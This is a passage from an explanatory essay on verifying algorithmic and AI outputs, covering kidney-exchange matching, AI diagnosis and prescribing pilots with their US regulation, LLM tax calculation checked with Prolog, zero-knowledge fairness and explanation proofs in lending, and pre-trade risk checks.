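If the programme allows only two-way swaps, it can arrange four transplants, for example by pairing A with B and D with E. This is provably the maximum because every possible swap either involves A or takes place among D, E and F, and only one swap from each group can go ahead. Finding the largest set of two-way swaps is the same problem as finding the largest set of pairings in a network, and the LEDA library has a 26-line checker for that problem.

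A three-way exchange raises the total to five transplants. D's donor gives to E's patient, E's donor to F's and F's donor to D's, while A and B swap. Six are impossible because the patients in B and C both need the kidney from A's donor. With hundreds of pairs, exchanges of three or more make the problem much harder, and there may be no such simple argument that a plan is the best possible. The solver would then need to record its reasoning in a proof log.

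There seems to be no published example of a kidney exchange programme that uses proof logging. The technique is well suited to the task, because matching consists of weighted yes-or-no choices, the form of problem that certified MaxSAT solvers handle. Several European programmes run their matching only every few months, so even a check that took 43 times as long as solving might be acceptable. A proof would assure patients that the programme had not missed a transplant because of a software error, which is a realistic concern given the solver errors described earlier.

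However, people have to agree on what "best" means. In the example, the programme could choose either B or C and still arrange five transplants, so it needs a rule for deciding between them. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) is about matching with fairness as a goal. The survey *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025) also cites work on patient choice and on the risk that planned transplants fall through.

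That risk can change which plan is best. Suppose each planned transplant passes its final laboratory test with probability q, independently of the others, and an exchange goes ahead only if all its transplants pass. A two-way exchange then produces 2q² transplants on average, and a three-way exchange produces 3q³. The three-way exchange is better only if q is above two-thirds. A proof that a plan has the most planned transplants would therefore not show that it will lead to the most operations.

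### Diagnosis

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is accurate but comes with no guarantee for an individual patient. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes it as simulating a panel of clinical experts. The system can ask for more information, order tests and revise its working diagnosis. The table shows results from a study published in *Science* in October 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

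| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

This is a strong reason to study the system in hospitals. But at 83% accuracy, it still misdiagnoses about 52 of the 304 complex cases, and the score can't be used to identify which ones. The researchers could count the errors because each case already had a final diagnosis. A new patient doesn't have one yet, so a checker has nothing to test the answer against. Conformal prediction would give only an error rate over many patients, and a robustness certificate would establish only that the answer is stable.

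The study compared the system with individual physicians, not with teams of specialists, and it did not measure whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the system's assessments of real patients with physicians' independent evaluations. If the two disagree, the researchers may still have to wait for a biopsy or months of follow-up to learn which was right.

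A few diagnoses have a formal standard. Doctors can diagnose diabetes when HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, is at least 6.5%, usually after a second test. A checker can confirm that both results meet this definition, but it cannot detect whether the laboratory mixed up the samples. A biopsy can provide a similar standard for cancer. A hospital could require a pathologist to confirm a model's diagnosis before major surgery. That rule would be easy to enforce, but some emergencies leave no time for confirmation.

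The lack of proofs for MAI-DxO's diagnoses is not enough reason to reject it, since physicians' diagnoses lack proofs too. If the results carried over to real patients, the system would correctly diagnose 47 more of every 100 very hard cases than a generalist with reference materials.

### The doctor as the checker

US law gives the doctor's review a formal role. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions, which FDA explains in guidance issued on 29 January 2026:

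1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not rely primarily on the software.

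For the last condition, FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The software should also show relevant patient information and point out missing or unexpected data. FDA does not think software for urgent decisions can meet this condition, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the advice. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), FDA has not made clear which decisions count as urgent.

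Small differences can change how FDA treats a program.

| Software for doctors | FDA's approach |
|---|---|
| Warns of drug interactions listed on current labels | Exempt if the doctor can review the basis |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is appropriate |
| Does the same but also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Regulated as a device |
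| Predicts the risk of a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours | Regulated as a device |

The exemption does not depend on a proof or a minimum accuracy. A proof could help a doctor review a dose if the software displayed it as ordinary arithmetic, such as "12 kg × 15 mg = 180 mg". A computer could check a long proof log, but the log would not help the doctor much.

For difficult judgements, access to the basis of a recommendation may not be enough. If a physician who would get 36% of the complex cases right alone overruled MAI-DxO at every disagreement, accuracy would fall from 83% to 36%, because every final diagnosis would be the physician's own. Approving every recommendation would keep accuracy at 83% but catch no errors. Review helps only if the physician can recognise which disagreements are the system's mistakes.

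The mammogram study described earlier suggests that this is difficult, since even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the software's suggestion was wrong. A program that accepted wrong outputs at a similar rate would not be considered a sound checker. The FDA recognises this tendency to over-rely on software, known as *automation bias*. The agency distinguishes between following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no warning, and notes that the bias increases when a decision is urgent. It advises that developers may need to test usability in some cases, but does not set a minimum share of errors that doctors must catch.

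### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot that gradually reduces the doctor's role. Nolla Health's app asks patients with mild to moderate acne about their medical history, analyses photos of their faces, and can then prescribe a skin treatment. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the company refers severe or complex cases to a doctor.

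Physicians approve each of the first 100 prescriptions before the pharmacy receives it. They then review prescriptions only after the AI has issued them. Sunil reports that this second stage runs to the 500th prescription, while KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes it as covering about 500 more patients. After that, physicians check only a sample. The company sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes.

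If the first 100 prescriptions contained no errors, then by the rule of three the error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 0.6% if the first 500 contained none. Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which could support a much stronger claim if those cases resembled its real patients and experts had established the right answers. An error rate below 1% may be acceptable for a mild skin treatment.

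Utah sets explicit targets in another pilot, in which a company called Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires a physician agreement rate above 98% for the first 250 decisions, which physicians review before the pharmacy receives them, and above 99% for the next 1,000. Monthly random checks follow. Legion could pass the second stage with nine disagreements, in which case the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 1.6%, at 95% confidence. The doctor and the AI may also make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that a decision is correct.

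Utah can run these trials because its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can work with the relevant regulator to temporarily adjust how a rule applies to one AI product. The office describes this power on its *Frequently Asked Questions* page. On FDA's reading of federal law, however, Nolla's app would probably not qualify for the decision-support exemption, because it analyses photos for a medical purpose and deals directly with patients.

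An earlier renewal pilot with the company Doctronic met strong opposition. Its data showed that the AI agreed with doctors in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). But the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote a letter urging the state to suspend the programme immediately, warning that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that human review in such pilots becomes occasional instead of continuous. The state involved members of the licensing board in planning the Nolla pilot.

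It is also unclear who is responsible for an AI's wrong prescription. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello explains that the courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor.

### What a certificate could replace

A formal certificate could replace some of the repeat checks that doctors, pharmacists and physicists do, such as recalculating a dose limit or comparing a prescription with a list of interactions. In Nolla's pilot, a checker could verify that every product is on the approved list and that the patient's answers do not conflict with the label. Unlike the physicians' review, this check would not need to loosen after the first few hundred patients.

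A proof of correctness could not replace a judgement about whether the photo shows acne or some other condition, or the follow-up that reveals whether the treatment worked. Physicians who no longer had to check the list could spend more time on these questions.

For acne creams, the proof may be of little use, because most errors do little lasting harm and someone could notice them at the patient's weekly check-ins. It would be more useful for birth control, which Nolla is considering. US labels warn women over 35 who smoke not to take combined pills, because of the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A checker could enforce that rule for every patient, but it would have to rely on what the patient says about smoking.

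## Finance

A tax bill follows from written rules and a list of facts, so a checker can establish whether it is right. No proof can establish in advance whether a borrower will repay, because that is a prediction. Many financial outputs combine rules and predictions, as when a lender applies a fixed cut-off to a predicted risk. The lender can prove that it applied the cut-off correctly, but it can prove only narrower claims about the prediction, such as that it used the approved model or that similar applicants would get the same decision.

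### Calculating a tax bill

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tests language models on 100 invented US tax cases. Each case describes a household, and the model must calculate its exact tax under nine sections of the federal tax code. The test's creators had edited these sections to remove ambiguity and translated them, along with the facts of each case, by hand into Prolog, a programming language that derives conclusions from stated rules and facts. With these translations, Prolog solves every case.

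The models worked in three ways. In the first, they calculated the tax directly from the text. In the second, they translated both the rules and the facts into Prolog, which then did the calculation. In the third, they translated only the facts, with five similar cases as examples, and Prolog applied the hand-written rules to those facts. If the Prolog program failed or took more than ten seconds, the system gave no answer.

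To compare wrong answers with refusals, Jurayj and colleagues estimated what each would cost:

- If the answer is too high, the cost is the overpayment.
- If it is too low by more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the true tax, the cost is a penalty of 20% of the shortfall.
- If the system refuses, the cost is $270, the average amount an American spends on filing taxes.
- Otherwise the cost is zero.

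Suppose the true tax is $40,000. An answer of $41,000 costs $1,000, and an answer of $30,000 costs $2,000. An answer of $36,000 is wrong but costs nothing, because the shortfall is below $5,000.

| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct calculation | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| o3, translates rules and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| GPT-5, translates facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |
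| GPT-4.1, translates facts only | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 |
| GPT-4.1, must also match its own direct calculation | 47 | 0 | 53 | $143 |

The two systems that got 86 and 87 cases right differ in average cost by a factor of almost 16. Refusals account for $13.50 of the average in both, so GPT-5's nine errors cost about $230 in total and GPT-4.1's eight errors about $23,400. One or two large errors can make up most of such a figure, and the 90% margin of error for GPT-4.1 is $342. The system in the last row gave no wrong answers, but it refused more than half of the cases, and 47 correct answers in a row are still consistent with an error rate of about 6%.

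Prolog's derivation works like a certificate, because anyone can check that the tax follows from the rules and the facts supplied. But nine of the 95 bills that GPT-5 produced with the hand-written rules were wrong. The rules and the calculation were right in those cases, so the errors must have come from GPT-5's translation of the facts. A taxpayer could catch some of these errors by checking a plain list of the facts, such as "married; two children; wages of $60,000". Ordinary tax software largely avoids the problem by asking for each fact in a form.

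Real tax law is also longer and less clear than the nine edited sections. Jurayj and colleagues point to a project that has encoded the French tax code, and to US companies that build similar rules into consumer software. Where experts already maintain such a program, proving that a particular tax bill follows from it would take little extra work.

### Settlement, margin and portfolios

Some calculations between financial firms have equally simple checks. Suppose bank A owes B £100 million, B owes C £90 million and C owes A £80 million. The banks can replace these three payments with two, in which A pays B and C £10 million each. A checker adds up what each bank owes and is due, and confirms that A owes £20 million overall while B and C are each due £10 million. No plan can move less than £20 million, because A has to pay out at least its net debt.

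Margin is the collateral that a firm must post to cover possible losses on its trades. A checker can confirm that a demand for margin follows from the firm's positions, current prices and an agreed formula, but not that the amount will cover losses from next week's price changes.

An investment portfolio can even have a proof that it is the best possible, but only for a given forecast. Suppose a fund divides its money between assets A and B. It expects their returns to vary independently, with standard deviations of 20% and 10%. If it puts a share a in A, the variance of its return is

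0.04a² + 0.01(1 − a)² = 0.05(a − 0.2)² + 0.008.

The squared term cannot be negative, so the variance is lowest when a is 0.2, which gives a standard deviation of about 8.9%. But if A and B in fact rise and fall together, this supposedly optimal portfolio has a standard deviation of 12%, compared with 10% for putting everything in B. For portfolios with many assets and limits, a solver can supply a dual bound like the one for power-station dispatch.

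### A fairness certificate for one applicant

Credit scoring consists almost entirely of prediction. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, describe a system that lets a lender prove something about a single decision while keeping its model secret. It works like a robustness certificate, except that its distance d ignores protected attributes such as sex. The certificate states a distance ε within which the model gives everyone, of either sex, the same decision as the applicant. This property is called *local individual fairness*. The process has five steps:

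1. Before it takes any applications, the lender publishes a commitment to the weights of its neural network.
2. An applicant sends in their details, and the network makes a decision.
3. The lender sets the protected attribute to each possible value in turn. For each value, it searches outward from the applicant's other details for the nearest point where the decision would change.
4. The lender reports the smallest of these distances as ε. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof that it did the search correctly and that the decision came from the committed weights.
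5. The applicant's computer checks the proof in seconds without seeing the weights.

A toy model shows what ε means. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a score above zero, where

score = 3 × income − 4 × debt + 2,

with both quantities on a standard scale, and the model takes one point off for women. An applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 0.5 would score 3 as a man and 2 as a woman. Moving a distance of d changes the score by at most 5d, because √(3² + 4²) = 5. The decision is therefore stable up to a distance of 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women, and the certificate gives ε = 0.4. If the model took off four points, a woman with these details would score −1. No value of ε would then satisfy the definition, because changing only the applicant's sex would change the decision.

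The search is harder in a real network, which divides all possible applications into regions and reduces to a linear formula within each. The lender starts in the applicant's region and keeps crossing the nearest unexplored border until it reaches one where the decision changes. The proof has to establish that the search began in the right region, that each new region adjoins the last, that the distances are right, that the lender took the borders in order of distance, and that the decision changes at the final one. To save work, the lender measures the distance to the flat surface that contains each border rather than to the border itself, which can make ε too small but never too large.

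On a set of German loan applications, generating a proof took an average of 1.17 minutes per applicant, and each proof was 43.5 kilobytes. US lenders have 30 days to answer a complete application, so a minute's delay would hardly matter. Model size is a bigger obstacle, because the networks had two hidden layers with no more than eight neurons each, and Yadav and colleagues accept that the method may not be practical for very large models.

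### What the fairness certificate misses

Like other robustness certificates, this one concerns only consistency, so a lender that refuses everybody would get an unlimited ε.

It can also miss discrimination that works through other details about the applicant. Suppose a model never uses ethnicity but refuses everyone in a district where most residents belong to one ethnic group. If the distance d includes the applicant's district, people in other districts may be too far away to count as similar, and each refused applicant could receive a large ε. Someone has to decide which differences between people should count and how large ε must be for a decision to pass.

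The proof would not reveal an error in the applicant's file, such as another person's unpaid debt, just as it would not reveal the mistyped weight in the dose example. It also does not cover how the model learned. If past loan officers turned down good borrowers from one group, a model trained on their decisions may repeat the pattern through details that d does not ignore.

### Fairness over many decisions

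Other systems prove statements about groups of applicants. A common one is *demographic parity*, which limits the difference between two groups' approval rates:

|Pr[approved | group a] − Pr[approved | group b]| ≤ θ.

If a lender approves 60% of one group and 55% of the other, the approval gap is five percentage points. In *OATH* (Franzese, Shahin Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024), the lender commits to its model and answers applicants at almost normal speed. An auditor later picks a random sample of the answers, and the lender proves that they came from the committed model. *FairZK* (2025) uses the model's weights and summary information about the applicants instead of running the model on individual cases. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) proved the approval gap on real US mortgage applications from 2022, in 32 batches.

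| System | What the proof covers | Scale | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | One applicant | Very small networks | 1.17 minutes on German loan data |
| OATH | A sample of past decisions | 42.5 million parameters | 9.7 seconds per decision, averaged over the audit |
| FairZK | The whole model | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
| ZK-SR117 | 32,768 mortgage applications | One model | Under 4 seconds per batch |

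Group proofs scale much better, but they guarantee little for any one applicant. A lender could approve the most creditworthy 60% of one group and a random 60% of the other. The gap in approval rates would be zero, yet many good borrowers in the second group would have been rejected in favor of worse ones.

Uddin and colleagues also found that a placeholder code in the mortgage data acted as an extreme value, which disrupted the proofs and distorted the fairness statistic. They dealt with this by publishing a fixed data-cleaning procedure, which an auditor also has to trust.

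Group statistics now matter less in US lending law. A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Under that test, a lender could be liable for a policy that harmed one group more than another, even if it did not intend to discriminate. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) notes that the rule leaves similar liability under the Fair Housing Act and state laws unchanged, so mortgage lenders still have reason to measure how their policies affect different groups.

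### Reasons for a refusal

US law gives each rejected credit applicant a right to the principal reasons. Under Regulation B, as quoted on the forum BankersOnline, it is not enough for a lender to say that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score". The official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a reason such as "length of residence" is enough.

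In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars that had applied these duties to algorithms (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The regulation and commentary still require specific and accurate reasons.

For a traditional scorecard, a checker can completely test the reasons a lender gives. One method the commentary accepts is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who narrowly passed. Suppose the applicant has 40 points for payment history, 10 for length of residence and 55 for income, and the averages are 70, 25 and 60. The shortfalls are 30, 15 and 5, so payment history comes first and length of residence second. A lender that gave income as the main reason would fail the check.

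A neural network has no separate points for each factor, so the lender has to estimate each factor's influence. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses a popular method called LIME, which generates artificial applicants similar to the real one, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The largest weights serve as the explanation. A lender that wanted to hide the real reasons could choose convenient artificial applicants or use a different model for the explanation. ExpProof prevents both, because the lender and the applicant each contribute to the random numbers used to generate the artificial applicants, and the lender has to prove that it used the committed model throughout. The proof checks a duality gap, as in the dispatch system, instead of repeating the fitting.

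On small networks, each proof took up to 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check. But the proof shows only that the lender ran LIME correctly. Yadav and colleagues warn that a developer can train a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations. LIME's weights are also only approximate, so the reason an applicant receives could be misleading even if the proof is valid.

### The European right to an explanation

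EU law requires a fuller explanation. In the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract of €10 a month, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm does not meet this requirement, according to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A zero-knowledge proof would not meet it either, since it contains no explanation for the person to understand.

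But the court suggested a kind of explanation that suits proofs well: telling the person the extent to which different data would have changed the result. If a lender writes, "With £3,000 less debt, you would have been approved," it can support this with two integrity proofs, one that the committed model refused the real application and one that it approved the altered version. Proving that £3,000 is the *smallest* sufficient reduction is harder, because the lender must rule out every smaller one. FairProof does something similar when it searches for the nearest change of decision.

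Proofs could also help when a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. The company must then give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. A proof would let the customer confirm that the explanation matches the secret model.

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, which applies from August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since delayed the high-risk rules, as the Commission had proposed. The new date for uses such as access to essential services is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The new right will probably have little effect on credit scoring before then, because it depends on a system's high-risk classification.

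### How US supervisors treat bank models

From 2011, US bank supervisors used the guidance SR 11-7 to assess how banks managed the risk of faulty models. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Uddin and colleagues published their system four months later but designed it around SR 11-7.

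The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance's methods concern models as a whole. Banks should assess a model's design, compare its outputs with actual outcomes and monitor it for declining performance. For a credit model, this means comparing predicted and actual defaults over many loans. The guidance doesn't call for a check of each output, but it allows one. It acknowledges that material risk can remain after rigorous validation, and advises users to supplement a model's output with other analysis. Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so a small checker would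 usually fall outside it.

This gives banks freedom, but nothing in the guidance lets a bank skip part of a model's validation because a checker tests every output. Since the guidance ties the amount of validation to the model's risk, a bank could argue that the checker lowers that risk and so justifies lighter validation.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. If a bank used a system like the one for tax, the language model would be excluded because it is generative, and the Prolog program would probably be excluded because it follows fixed rules. The bank's general risk controls would still have to cover both. The agencies plan to request public comments on AI models, including generative and agentic ones, according to KPMG (2026).

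### Errors that nobody can undo

Many financial errors are easier to repair than medical ones. A taxpayer who pays too much can claim a refund, and a lender can reconsider a refusal, although the applicant may by then have lost the house they wanted to buy. A proof is most useful here when the two sides have opposing interests and one of them cannot see the model. A rejected borrower, for example, has little reason to trust the lender's assurance that it used the approved model.

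Automated trading leaves less time to correct errors. In August 2012 the US firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after faulty software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and most of the trades stood. A checker that examines each order before it leaves the firm is probably more valuable than any other proof in this section, because the rules are numerical, the check takes a tiny fraction of a second and losses from a bad order may be permanent. US brokers with direct access to exchanges must already run automated checks of this kind. The firm runs the checker itself, so the check needs no cryptography.

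The difficulty lies in choosing the limits. A cap on each order does not stop a faulty program from sending thousands of small ones. As with repeated doses of a drug, the rule has to count what is already in the system:

shares held + open buy orders + new buy order ≤ limit.

If the limit is 100,000 shares and the firm holds 70,000 with open buy orders for another 20,000, the checker rejects an order for 15,000 more. The holding then stays within the limit whichever orders are filled. A similar rule can limit sales.

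Even this rule does not limit the total loss. A program that buys 1,000 shares at £20.01 and sells them at £20.00 loses £10 each time. After 100,000 rounds it has lost £1 million, though it never held more than 1,000 shares. The firm also needs a rule that stops trading once losses reach a set amount. That rule cannot guarantee that the final loss stays within that amount, because the price of any shares the firm still holds may keep falling before it sells them.

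Rejecting an order is usually a safe fallback, but not if the firm needs the trade to reduce its risk. A checker that halts all trading after a large loss may leave the firm holding the shares that are losing money. A better rule would still allow sales that reduce the holding, with a person deciding how quickly to make them.
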